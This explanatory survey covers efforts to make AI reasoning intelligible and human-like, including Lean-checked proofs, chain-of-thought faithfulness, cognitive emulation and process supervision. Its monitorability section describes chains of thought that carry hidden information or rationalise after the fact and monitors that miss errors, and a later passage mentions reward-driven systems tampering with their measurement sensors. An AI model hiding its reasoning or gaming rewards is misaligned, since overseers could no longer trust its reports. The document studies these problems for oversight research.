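# Making AI reasoning intelligible to people and consistent with human thinking

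## What it means for a machine to reason in a human way

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now draw conclusions in medicine, finance, software and mathematics, but the people who use those conclusions often cannot follow how the systems reached them. In response, some researchers try to build machines that reason as people do, while others accept that machines will reason differently and look for ways to make the reasoning readable or the result checkable. Both efforts draw on logic and cognitive science, the study of how minds process information, and both go back to the theorem-proving programs of the 1950s and 1960s.

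An AI system can be right for reasons nobody can follow. A clear example came in September 2026, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated answer to a question about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. The proof purports to show that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point at which the equations break down, in finite time. OpenAI released a 166-page written argument and a version in Lean, a programming language in which proofs are written as code and a computer checks the logic of each step. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), few mathematicians doubt the result, because the Lean code compiled, but they have learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained to NPR that readers cannot tell from the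 paper which parts are important and which are routine. Three weeks earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had warned in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that a verified proof of a major result might soon exist that no human understood well enough to explain.

Most fields have no equivalent of Lean. A physician who receives a machine's diagnosis has to judge it by its reasons or take it on trust. A good record on past cases is only limited reassurance, because current systems solve expert-level problems and still fail in unintuitive ways, as Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe in *AI alignment is a human problem*.

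### Three goals that come apart

Inference means drawing a conclusion from information, whether a person or a machine does it. (Engineers also use "inference" to mean running a trained model, which is a separate sense.) Someone who wants machine inference to be more human may want it to be intelligible, human-like, or endorsed by people. Reasoning is intelligible when a person can follow it well enough to judge it and predict where it may fail. It is human-like when it uses considerations, concepts and steps similar to those people use on the same task. People endorse it when, after reflection, they accept it as a good way to reach the conclusion.

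Automated logic shows that an argument can be checkable yet very unlike human thought. *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* (Robinson, 1965) introduced resolution, a rule of inference for computers. In its simplest form, the rule takes "A or B" and "not A or C" and concludes "B or C", because A cannot be both true and false. To prove a claim, a program adds the claim's negation to the premises and applies the rule repeatedly until it reaches a contradiction. This can take thousands of steps, all of which a short program can check. But mathematicians don't argue this way, and a reader who has verified every step may still not see the main idea of the proof.

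Robinson intended machine reasoning to differ from human reasoning. Logicians had traditionally kept each step small enough for a person to grasp "in a single intellectual act". He pointed out that a machine does not need that limit. Its rule must yield only valid consequences, and a computer must be able to decide whether the rule has been applied correctly.

Reasoning can also be easy to follow without being how people think. Several research groups have modelled human decisions, such as how to divide scarce resources, as a weighted sum, in which each factor earns points and the option with the highest total is chosen. This method is easy to follow, but Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning*, note that when researchers interviewed decision-makers, they found that many apply rules with thresholds, which a weighted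 sum does not capture.

An expert's hunch is human reasoning that other people cannot inspect. A nurse, for example, may feel that a patient is about to get worse without being able to say why. A stereotype is familiar and easy to state, but most people reject it on reflection as a ground for a decision. Keswani and colleagues argue that many users would refuse reasoning that relied on gender or ethnicity in ways that reinforce inequality, even if it made the predictions more accurate. They also imagine a hiring manager who sincerely values educational diversity but whose choices strongly favour degrees from elite universities. A system that learned only from her choices would copy that preference, even though she rejects it.

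Their own aim, cognitive alignment, combines several of these demands. A cognitively aligned AI reasons as its users do, or as they would with enough time and information, and reports that reasoning truthfully. Allowing for more time and information shifts the target from what people do towards what they would endorse. Truthful reporting is an extra requirement because a system could reason just like its user and then misdescribe its reasoning.

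Tao finds a similar separation inside mathematics. He starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible, but has to keep amending it. The solutions must be correct, other mathematicians must be able to read them, and the community must then digest and accept them, which authors and their tools cannot bring about alone. He also argues that an AI-polished proof can be easy to read but hard to learn from. The difficult passages in a human proof usually show signs of effort, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and AI polishing can remove these signs, which show the reader where to slow down.

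### What "the same reasoning" means

Two systems that give the same answers may have little else in common. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing any information-processing system, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to AI. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and what the ideal solution looks like. The algorithmic level covers the representations and procedure it uses to reach a solution, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

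One of Marr's examples was a cash register. Shoppers expect the total to be the same whatever order the items are rung up in, and that expectation identifies the problem as addition. A shop assistant with a pencil solves the same problem, but adds columns of decimal digits and carries the tens, while an electronic register typically works in binary, so the two differ at the algorithmic level. They also differ in hardware, since the assistant uses neurons and the register uses circuits.

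The claim that a machine reasons like a person is about the algorithmic level, meaning the steps it takes to reach an answer. Matching human answers does not establish this claim, and neither does brain-like hardware. Keswani and colleagues reject the argument that, because the brain inspired their design, neural networks already think as people do. Even at the algorithmic level, a user who wants an AI that "thinks like me" could mean several things. For example, a radiologist may care about fine features of an image, while an internist may care about test results and the patient's circumstances. Keswani and colleagues lean towards matching the factors people consciously weigh in a particular decision, which is testable but leaves out whatever people do without noticing.

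To understand a system's reasoning, people usually also need an account of its procedure, but knowing the problem it was built to solve can explain a surprising amount. Engineers first train language models to predict the next piece of a text. McCoy and colleagues reasoned from this fact alone, without tracing the models' procedure, that such models should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where that shouldn't matter. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, a 2023 model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29.

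People can endorse or reject a system's reasoning at either of the upper two levels. They may object to the problem it solves, or accept the problem but object to the considerations it uses, as with the stereotype. A description can also be accurate at one level and wrong at another. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) makes this point about rules and logic, which may describe well the problem that a mind or a network solves even if nothing inside it manipulates symbols. A claim that a model "reasons logically" therefore needs to specify the level.

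### From imitation and explanation to neural networks

Early AI research tried to match human thinking at the algorithmic level, meaning the steps people take to reach an answer. In the mid-1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote a program to find proofs in the logic of *Principia Mathematica*. According to *Early History of ATP*, a history of automated theorem proving, they wanted it to emulate the way a person might look for such proofs. Newell and Simon tested its successor, the General Problem Solver, more directly against people. They asked students to think aloud while working on logic problems, then compared the transcripts with the program's record of its steps. A mismatch counted against the program as a theory of human thought, even when it found the answer. Resolution, a proof method developed a few years later, gave up this comparison with human reasoning in exchange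 for efficiency.

Expert systems, which stored specialists' knowledge as hand-written rules, were meant to be intelligible. MYCIN, a research prototype of the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list the rules that had contributed to a diagnosis, so a doctor could dispute a particular one. But the list did not show the diagnostic strategy behind the rules, so GUIDON, a later teaching program, had to add rules to explain it. SOPHIE, which taught electronics troubleshooting, was an early example of a system whose helpful explanations differed from the computation behind its answers. It explained its work in qualitative terms that a student could follow, but relied in the end on a numerical circuit simulator.

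Neural networks ended both practices in mainstream AI. A network stores what it has learned as numerical connection strengths, billions of them in a large model, with no list of rules for a doctor to dispute or sequence of named steps to compare with a transcript. By the 1990s researchers were trying to extract rules from trained networks. The field of explainable AI grew from such efforts, and its explanations have had mixed results with the people meant to use them. Language models later began to produce text that looked like a think-aloud report.

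### How a language model writes its reasoning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, the network turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and transforms the result. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

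This design limits how much the model can work out before it writes anything. A single pass allows only a fixed number of successive operations, set by the number of layers, and in the standard design only the chosen token passes from the last layer back to the first. The model therefore has to write out the intermediate steps of a longer calculation. To calculate 17 × 24, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the sum is 408. Once it has written 340, every later pass can use that number as input.

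A model's chain of thought is the text it writes between receiving a question and giving its answer. Writing it can change what the model concludes as well as how the answer looks. In a gambling task that Ku and colleagues describe, language models chose almost perfectly rationally when they wrote out their reasoning first. When they didn't, their choices were noisy, and they sometimes ignored the probabilities altogether.

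A chain of thought initially resembles human reasoning because the model learned from text that people wrote. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a problem with a known answer, a program scores each final answer, and training adjusts the network to make the token sequences in successful attempts more probable. Habits that raise the success rate, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach, become more common in the model's writing. The basic method does not reward clarity, so a model that reasoned in a private shorthand would score just as well if its answers were equally accurate.

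*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) argues that if a model is rewarded mainly for proofs that a proof checker accepts, it has no incentive to make them legible. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) predicts a subtler result, "odorless" proofs that look well written and pass the checker but give little insight into the field around them. Both papers reason from incentives, so measurements are needed to show how far real chains of thought have drifted from legible reasoning.

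### Legible, faithful, monitorable

Three properties determine how much a reader can learn from a chain of thought, and people often present evidence for one as if it were evidence for another.

Legibility is how easily a given reader can follow the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has graders score it from 0 to 4, imagining a typical person who reads the language of the original question and has no outside tools. The score does not depend on the quality of the reasoning or on its completeness, which is scored separately. A chain of thought that contains every step but is in the wrong language could therefore get full marks for completeness and 0 for legibility.

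Faithfulness is how far the stated reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. The Navier–Stokes proof offers a parallel, because checking its Lean code does not check the 166-page written argument. As *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains, a Lean proof shows only that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, and someone still has to compare that statement with the intended claim. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) also compared the written and Lean arguments and found that they differ. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and proves a weaker bound by a different calculation. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the Lean check cannot show it to be right.

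Researchers gave OpenAI's chatbot a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to translate this argument into Lean, the chatbot returned a valid proof with the correct factors. A user who saw only that the code compiled would have believed the mistaken argument.

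A chain of thought can likewise be a readable account of something other than what happened. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list three ways for this to occur, each with its own test:

- The model may settle on an answer early and write a justification afterwards. Researchers look for this by planting a cue that sways the answer and seeing whether the chain of thought mentions it.
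- The model may need the extra passes that writing provides while the words themselves do not describe the work. Altering or cutting the text, and watching whether performance falls as expected, probes for this.
- The wording may carry information that an ordinary reader cannot see. If a paraphrase that keeps the apparent meaning lowers performance, the exact words were doing hidden work.

Monitorability is how well an observer can detect some property of a model's behaviour from its chain of thought, so it depends on the observer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had models analyse computer code for security flaws, then gave a jury of three other AI models the code, the reasoning, the answer and the reference answer. The jury graded 42% of one model's 59 held-out analyses correctly, while always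 answering "correct" would have scored 53%. In one case the model claimed that null characters inside a string would cause a memory overflow, which is impossible because all the functions involved stop at the same null character. The jury had all the information it needed to find this error but accepted the analysis unanimously, while two human experts rejected it.

A second experiment by Li and colleagues showed the reverse. They added to factual questions hints that appealed to an authority, and a monitor correctly identified the cases where the answer had changed. But a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, and seven analyses of the model's internals did not isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The monitor's success therefore does not show whether the reasoning was faithful. Both experiments are small, and a better jury might have caught the null-character error,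 but they are enough to show that the properties need separate evidence.

Davies and Bearman arrange the requirements for monitoring as a chain. Complex reasoning must require the model's chain of thought, the text must be readable and faithful, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and reading the reasoning must add something to watching the model's actions. The hint experiment did not meet the last requirement. It also suggests that monitoring does not always require faithful reasoning, since a monitor can sometimes succeed using only the output.

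### Three views and five questions

Proposals for machine reasoning fall into three camps. The first wants machines to reason as people do. Keswani and colleagues want this at least where the stakes are high and users ask for it. The company Conjecture wants it for different reasons. Its proposal, cognitive emulation, would build AI from understood parts that reproduce human thought processes and stay within human-level abilities. The second camp asks only that machines work in steps people can read, whether or not a person would have taken them. The third would let machines reason however they reason best and focus on checking the results, as Lean does, or on translating the internal computation into terms people understand.

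Approaches to making AI reason in a human way differ on five questions. The first is how closely current models already reason like people, which determines how much work is left in imitating human reasoning or translating machine reasoning into human terms. The second and third are whether written reasoning shows how the model reached its answer, and whether it stays readable as developers train models for performance. The case for readable steps depends on both. The fourth is whether human-like reasoning helps people judge an AI's answers. Experiments can test this, and much of the case for building human-like reasoning rests on the results. The fifth is whose reasoning should be the standard, since people disagree with one another and make systematic errors.

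## The view that machines should reason as people do

Some researchers, including Keswani and colleagues, want machines to reason as people do so that users can trust them with serious decisions. Others want it for safety, because people already know a good deal about how human thinking goes wrong. The safety argument comes from Conjecture, a London AI safety company that Connor Leahy and two colleagues started in 2022. Both groups need a way to find out how people reason and to build a machine that does the same. Researchers have tried this for moral choices and for the concepts a computer uses to sort images.

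### Delegating a decision

Keswani and colleagues ask readers to imagine a physician who must choose which dying patient receives a donated kidney, in a hospital that requires an AI to make the choice on the physician's behalf. One AI decides as the physician would when calm and rested. Another reaches similar decisions by a mechanism the physician understands but finds foreign. The researchers presume that many people would choose the first AI if the two were about equally accurate.

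They argue that human-like AI may be the only kind that some people, organisations or governments will trust to act for them unsupervised, not that it is always best when the stakes are high. They accept that users may not care how an AI predicts the weather or finds a bug in a program, and that someone with a low opinion of human judgement may prefer a machine that thinks differently. Their small survey found the preference for human-like AI strongest in areas such as medical allocation and moral advice.

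Part of the argument is that unfamiliar reasoning takes more effort to follow, because people tend to interpret another mind by comparing it with their own and have to set their own view aside first. Keswani and colleagues infer that users will understand an AI more easily if its reasoning is familiar, though they note that nobody has tested this directly.

They also argue that an AI standing in for someone should act for reasons that person accepts. Suppose the AI picks the same patient a physician would have picked, but for a reason the physician considers irrelevant. A physician who cares about deciding for the right reasons could fairly say that the AI had not decided on her behalf. Explaining the AI's reasoning better would not meet this concern, because she objects to the reasoning itself.

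### Two complaints about current methods

The first complaint is that nobody can verify the explanations current systems give. Developers commonly collect large numbers of human choices between two options and train a neural network to predict them. Other tools then try to explain the network's decisions, many by taking one decision at a time and looking for factors that would have changed it. A tool might find, correctly, that a patient would have received the kidney if she had been waiting two years longer. The physician still wouldn't know how the system weighs everything else or what it will decide for the next patient.

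Written principles do not solve the problem either. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers against a list of rules, and developers train it on the results. The rules affect the network only through this training. If the model later cites a rule, an observer cannot tell whether that rule influenced the decision or would influence one in an unfamiliar case.

The second complaint, that the process is foreign, can apply even to a system that anyone can inspect. Suppose an AI awards points for each dependant a patient has, while a physician cares only whether the patient has any. The AI can show the physician its exact formula, but the physician would never decide that way. Developers need models whose workings are open to view to meet the first complaint, and to meet the second they also need to know how people actually decide, which Keswani and colleagues say they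 rarely check.

### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture was worried about very powerful AI systems. In *Cognitive Emulation: A Naive AI Safety Proposal* (February 2023), it objected that developers were making AI more capable by training larger networks they did not understand. They could not predict what such a system would be able to do, and users of GPT-3 were still discovering new abilities and failures long after its release. Conjecture wanted systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." An ordinary chess engine can beat a grandmaster by searching far more positions than any person could consider, but a cognitive emulation would have to play well using the kinds of plans and patterns that human players use.

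Conjecture wanted a logical emulation of thought, as opposed to a physical emulation of a brain. A logical emulation would reproduce the steps of thinking, which Marr called the algorithmic level, and either a neural network or ordinary code could carry them out. A physical emulation would simulate a particular person's neurons. People might trust the copy because they trusted the copying process, but its workings would be as opaque as the original brain's.

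The condition was that nothing unaccounted for should happen underneath. Conjecture compared this to Rust, a programming language that prevents certain memory errors by default. A programmer who needs to bypass that protection must label the code "unsafe", so reviewers know where to look. Conjecture wanted similar labels on every part of an AI that worked without anyone knowing how. It called these parts "Magic" and expected to need some, but wanted designers to use as few as possible and record where and why they used them.

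Conjecture also counted much of human intuition as Magic. A chess master plays well partly because of an intuitive feel for the position, and an emulation that plays for the same reasons needs an equivalent of that feel. The obvious candidate is a trained network that nobody fully understands, so copying human thought more closely can make a system less intelligible.

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation*, a company page from July 2023, describes the idea in more practical terms. Developers would divide a human task into explicit steps and build a narrow module for each, using language models sparingly and for predictable jobs. Users would read the workflow in ordinary language and edit it when it went wrong. Conjecture ruled out end-to-end training, in which a single optimisation process shapes everything between input and final action, because designers would not understand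 how the system got its goals.

The plan also limited what the systems could do. Laws and institutions are designed for beings with roughly human abilities, so a machine that reliably stayed within that range could work under existing rules. As a test, Conjecture proposed that the designers of any scheme involving people should be able to replace those people with emulations without drastically changing how the scheme behaves. Conjecture accepted that such systems would take longer to build than conventional ones and would be less powerful than a superintelligence. It hoped to use them for research on controlling stronger AI.

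### Human-like does not mean well-intentioned

One objection to this view is that people do terrible things. Psychopaths plan and draw conclusions in recognisably human ways, but without the empathy that restrains most people. Critics of human-like AI conclude that copying human reasoning makes a machine capable, but that someone still has to give it acceptable aims.

Conjecture argued that people know roughly where human thinking works and how badly it tends to fail, but have no such knowledge of other kinds of intelligence. It did not claim that people are inherently safe, or that human thinking would stay reliable in conditions very unlike ordinary life. One commenter on the proposal doubted that people understand even human thinking this well, because they have run corporations for a long time and still don't know how to stop corporate leaders from behaving recklessly, including in the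 race to build AI.

Another problem is that Conjecture expected to leave out most human emotions, values and desires, which it thought were largely separable from the ability to reason. If empathy is left out, the system resembles the psychopath in the objection more than an ordinary person. Conjecture's safeguard was that the system would not stray into dangerous behaviour when a careful user gave it a task. Conjecture admitted that a malicious or negligent user could still cause a disaster.

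The objection also applies to cognitive alignment, since an AI that reasons like its user will serve that user's purposes, good or bad. Keswani and colleagues aim for reasoning that users endorse on reflection, which would help with a bias the user regrets but not with cruelty the user is content with.

Conjecture said at the outset that it would share few technical details because other companies were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. Neither of its 2023 documents reports a test of a working system. In March 2026 Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, announced that the company was closing and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. The closure does not by itself show that Conjecture's ideas were wrong, but the company's main technical claim, that understood parts can be combined into a generally useful system,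 has not been demonstrated.

### When two rules make the same choices

Anyone who wants to copy a person's reasoning has to discover it first, and the person's choices may not reveal it. Suppose a hospital wants to model how a doctor allocates kidneys, using the number of years of life each patient would gain from a transplant and the number of years each has waited. Two simple rules might describe her decisions:

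- Rule 1 gives each patient a score, equal to the life-years gained plus twice the years waited, and picks the higher score.
- Rule 2 picks the patient who would gain more life-years if the gap is more than five years. Otherwise it picks the one who has waited longer.

| Patient A | Patient B | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 gained, 1 waited | 5 gained, 3 waited | A (14 against 11) | A (gap of 7) |
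| 10 gained, 1 waited | 8 gained, 4 waited | B (12 against 16) | B (gap of 2) |
| 12 gained, 1 waited | 8 gained, 2 waited | A (14 against 12) | B (gap of 4) |

If the hospital's records contained only cases like the first two, both rules would predict the doctor's choices perfectly, but they would give the kidney to different people in the third case. The rules also describe different values. Under Rule 1, one more year of waiting always makes up for two life-years. Under Rule 2, no amount of waiting makes up for a large difference in life gained, and a small difference is ignored. A system can therefore match a person's choices perfectly and still reason differently from that person.

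More records would help only if they included cases on which the rules disagree. Keswani and colleagues devote much of their research agenda to finding better evidence. They suggest asking people to explain each choice, then varying the features they mention to see whether their later choices fit the explanation. Researchers could also hide the facts of a case behind panels and record which facts a person uncovers first or returns to, or track eye movements. People misreport their reasons and may look at a fact without using it, so Keswani and colleagues would put most trust in conclusions that several methods support.

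They would then show people an editable model of their own reasoning. A doctor might see a graph of how much each additional dependant adds to a patient's priority, and flatten the curve after the first. She might also notice habits she wants to change. Participants in earlier studies have reported not yet knowing how they want to decide, which could make the exercise difficult.

A machine's reasoning may not need to match a person's exactly. Military medics say they are willing to let colleagues decide whom to treat first, even if those colleagues would take somewhat more or less personal risk than they would. But medics who ignore group membership are often unwilling to delegate to people who favour their own group. Keswani and colleagues conclude that an AI needs to treat some features of a person's reasoning as flexible and others as fixed limits.

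### Fitting only plausible models

Researchers can also narrow the possibilities by deciding in advance what a human decision process can look like. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) do this for choices between two options. They assume that a person works in two stages. The person first edits each feature of the options, perhaps by ignoring it, checking only whether it passes a threshold, or giving less weight to each further increase, and then combines the edited features and compares the options.

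They derive this structure from axioms, which are assumptions about the probability that a person will choose one option over another:

- **Complementarity:** the order of the options makes no difference. If the person picks A over B with probability 0.7, the probability of picking B over A is 0.3.
- **Weak transitivity:** the probabilities for A against B and for B against C are enough to work out the probability for A against C. The same continuous function does this for every set of three options.
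- **Codomain span:** for any option and any probability between 0 and 1, some other option exists that the first would beat with exactly that probability. This is a technical condition that lets the transitivity function cover the full range of probabilities.
- **Noninteractive compositionality:** if two changes affect different features of an option, the effect of making both can be worked out from the effect of each.
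- **Conditionally interactive compositionality:** this is a looser alternative to the previous axiom. It lets certain features change how the person treats the others, as when life-years matter only for patients without dependants.

Complementarity rules out very little by itself. Cousins and colleagues show that, for any list of options, a suitable numbering can reproduce every pattern of choices that satisfies complementarity. They give each option a different power of two, so the difference between two numbers identifies the pair. A table can then match each difference to whatever probability the person assigns to that pair.

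The other axioms do most of the work. Together, complementarity, weak transitivity and codomain span imply that each option has a score and that the choice depends only on the difference between scores. If features also combine without interacting, the score is a sum of separate contributions, one for each feature:

P(A over B) = σ[(h₁(A) + h₂(A) + …) − (h₁(B) + h₂(B) + …)]

Here h₁(A) is the contribution of A's first feature, h₂(A) that of its second, and so on. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns a difference in scores into a probability. With the common logistic curve, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If a doctor picks A over B with odds of 3 to 1, and B over C with the same odds, she picks A over C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time.

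Each contribution can have its own shape. If every h is a straight line, the result is logistic regression, a standard statistical method that uses a weighted sum. Rule 1 in the kidney example is such a sum. For someone who cares only whether a patient has dependants, the contribution would jump between zero dependants and one, then stay flat.

Rule 2 cannot take this form. Consider patients A (12 life-years gained, 1 year waited), B (8, 2) and C (4, 3). Rule 2 picks B over A because the gap in life-years is only four and B has waited longer. It picks C over B for the same reason, but A over C because that gap is eight. No set of scores can rank B above A, C above B and A above C, so any model that scores patients must get at least one of the three choices wrong.

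The rule also breaks weak transitivity directly. For three other patients, (5, 1), (4, 2) and (3, 3), Rule 2 again picks the second over the first and the third over the second, but this time it picks the third over the first. The first two results are the same as before but the last is different, so no single function can derive the last from the other two.

Rule 2 is easy to state, and a doctor might plausibly follow it. Psychologists have documented circular choices like this since at least 1969. Cousins and colleagues say their axioms describe the process a person would ideally follow, and they acknowledge that real decisions can violate them. They leave open whether a model that excludes such violations is aligned with how people think or with an idealized version of it.

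### What the models recovered

Cousins and colleagues tested their approach on kidney choices from an earlier project, with 15 participants in one study and 40 in another. The participants saw pairs of patients described by features such as life-years gained, number of dependants and alcoholic drinks per day. The researchers also created five simulated decision-makers whose rules they knew. They fitted a separate model to each real or simulated person using 70% of the choices, tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this 20 times. These are the average accuracies for their model and three of the alternatives:

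| Model | 15 participants | 40 participants | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the two-stage model predicted about as well as logistic regression. The differences between the best models were small compared with the spread in the results, which was typically around five percentage points or more. The two-stage model's main advantage was what it revealed about the person's decisions.

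One participant, P4, gave most weight to dependants and alcohol and almost none to past crimes. According to the two-stage model, the difference between no dependants and one mattered much more to P4 than the difference between one and two, and P4 considered life gained only when the patient had no dependants. Logistic regression identified the features that mattered most but missed both patterns. It predicted 76% of P4's choices correctly, compared with 78% for the two-stage model, so accuracy alone gave little reason to prefer either model.

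Nobody knows how P4 really decided, so the description is a hypothesis. The simulated cases are a stricter test. One simulated decision-maker gave one point to the patient who would gain more life-years, one to any patient with dependants, and one to any patient who had waited more than six years, then added random noise. The two-stage model recovered both thresholds. It could only approximate the life-years rule, which gives one point however large the gap between the patients, because no fixed score for each patient can reproduce that rule exactly.

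These results show that a model can recover some human-like rules when the researchers have chosen a suitable family of models, but not that users would recognise the rules as their own. Cousins and colleagues say that user studies are still needed to test whether people understand and trust the models.

### Giving a vision model human concepts

Unlike the kidney models, which start with a short list of named features, an image-recognition network turns each picture into a long series of numbers, and pictures with similar numbers count as alike. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, found that these similarities often differ from the ones people see. Networks captured close relationships, such as those between dog breeds, better than broad ones, such as dogs and fish both being animals. One network gave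 lizards numbers similar to those of some plants and fruits because the pictures shared textures, colours or backgrounds.

The researchers set out to correct this with human judgements from an odd-one-out task. People see three pictures and choose the one that least belongs. If they reject a chair shown with a dog and a fish, they have treated the dog and the fish as the most similar pair. Large numbers of such judgements are expensive to collect, so Muttenthaler and colleagues used a relatively small existing set to train a "teacher" model that could produce more:

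1. They took a large image network and learned a transformation of its numbers that brought its similarities closer to people's. The training target included uncertainty. If people were likely to split 70–20–10 over three pictures, the teacher learned to approximate that split instead of only the most popular answer.
2. They used the teacher to sort pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection, into broad groups. They then formed sets of three by drawing two pictures from one group and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for each set.
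3. They trained other networks, the "students", to reproduce those probabilities. A penalty for changing a student too much helped preserve what it already knew.

On new examples of the original task, the teacher agreed with people 61.7% of the time. The estimated maximum was 66.7%, because people do not always agree with one another. The researchers then tested the students on new judgements from 473 people. On comparisons between broad categories, the students' agreement with the majority answer rose from 36–57% before training to 66–69% afterwards. Random guessing would give 33%. An individual person agreed with the majority of the others only 62% of the time, so the students predicted the common answer better than a typical participant did.

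The gains were smaller for fine distinctions within a category, where most networks rose from 46–58% to around 60%. Several networks were already good at spotting the boundary between categories and had little room to improve. The students' uncertainty also became more like people's. On broad comparisons, its correlation with how long people took to answer rose from almost zero to about 0.5 after training, so the networks tended to be less certain about the sets that people found harder.

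Muttenthaler and colleagues changed which things the networks treat as similar, and this is part of reasoning with human concepts. They did not make the networks' calculations readable or make them follow human steps. A student network that groups lizards with other animals still does so through millions of numerical operations. The training data also combined judgements from many people, so it could not capture differences between individuals or cultures, which Muttenthaler and colleagues list as a limitation.

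### The cost in accuracy

The other major objection is that human-like machines will perform worse. If the best way to solve a problem is one that no person would use, a machine required to think like a person cannot use it. Conjecture's own proposal compares two chess programs to explain why its approach would be slower. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion in 1997, required a great deal of specialised human work. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, was much stronger and in some respects simpler.

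Keswani and colleagues reply by extending an argument about interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that such models need not be less accurate than opaque ones. Keswani and colleagues see no reason in principle why human-like models must be less accurate either, and cite the kidney results as an early case in which they were not.

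The reply works best when the machine's job is to predict what a person would decide. Restricting the choice of models reduces accuracy only if it excludes a better one. Here the person's reasoning produced the answers, so a family of models that includes that reasoning excludes nothing important, and it may need fewer examples because there are fewer possibilities to rule out. Keswani and colleagues go further and suggest that asking people for their reasons could eventually make human-like models more accurate than the alternatives. They also suggest that developers could address the worry about collecting enough data on a single user by starting with narrow tasks and learning from explanations as well as choices.

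Diagnosis and chess are different because a correct or better answer exists whatever the user thinks. The kidney results can't show whether reasoning as people do helps with such problems, since they measured agreement with each participant and there is no independent standard for who should have received the kidney. The image networks provide more relevant evidence. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested them on ordinary classification tasks, giving them just one labelled example of each category. Training on human similarity judgments improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. On a collection of photographs that networks tend to misclassify, it improved the accuracy of every network tested, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

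So human knowledge can improve a machine's performance on tasks with right answers. But the image networks kept all their original computing power and gained extra information. Conjecture wanted to limit machines to human-level abilities, which is a much tighter restriction, and the image results do not show how much performance would be lost that way. Keswani and colleagues accept that if one AI is dramatically more accurate than another, that may be reason enough to prefer it, even if it reasons less like a person.

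## The view that machines should reason in steps people can read

Some researchers want AI to reason in text that people can inspect, even if it takes steps that no person would have chosen. People could then check its reasoning the way an accountant checks a colleague's tax calculation, by reading each line, without knowing how the colleague thinks. These researchers disagree about whether developers should train the steps directly or leave them untrained, so that the text remains useful evidence of what the model is doing.

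### Judging the work instead of the result

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made an early case for readable steps in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), an essay about the aims of their research organisation, Ought. An outcome-based system is trained by making whatever changes improve the score of its final results, so its individual parts need not make sense. A process-based system divides a task into smaller pieces that people understand, and people judge how well it does each one.

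Proponents of this view give the example of a person deciding whether to take iron supplements. A process-based assistant would first clarify which supplement and which benefit the person has in mind, then search for studies. It would check whether each study was a randomised trial and whether its participants resembled the user, discard the studies that failed, and summarise the rest. A user who disagreed with the answer could find the step that went wrong. People already trust some things on this basis. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

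Ought gave two reasons for building AI this way. First, many important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy decades ahead, don't produce results soon enough for a system to learn from them. Second, a system that learns from a measure of success is rewarded for anything that raises the measure, which could include tampering with the sensors that record it. Conjecture's modular workflows, proposed a year later, look similar, but Conjecture also wanted to limit systems to human-level abilities, which Ought's argument doesn't require.

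The essay conceded that developers can almost always improve any single measure by training the whole system on it, but this changes what the parts do until nobody can interpret them separately. This had already happened in computer vision and language processing. Ought hoped that an advanced process-based system might protect its own structure by having one component review proposed changes and reject those that blurred the components' roles. A reader replied that the people running the system, under pressure to get better results, would have little reason to include such a safeguard. The reader thought modular systems were more likely to prevail by being cheaper, since one general-purpose vision network could serve many products.

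### Scoring each step

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, OpenAI researchers Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared process supervision, which means feedback on each step of a maths solution, with outcome supervision, which means feedback only on the final result. An earlier study of grade-school maths had found that the two methods led to similar accuracy. Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, far more human feedback and a harder set of problems called MATH.

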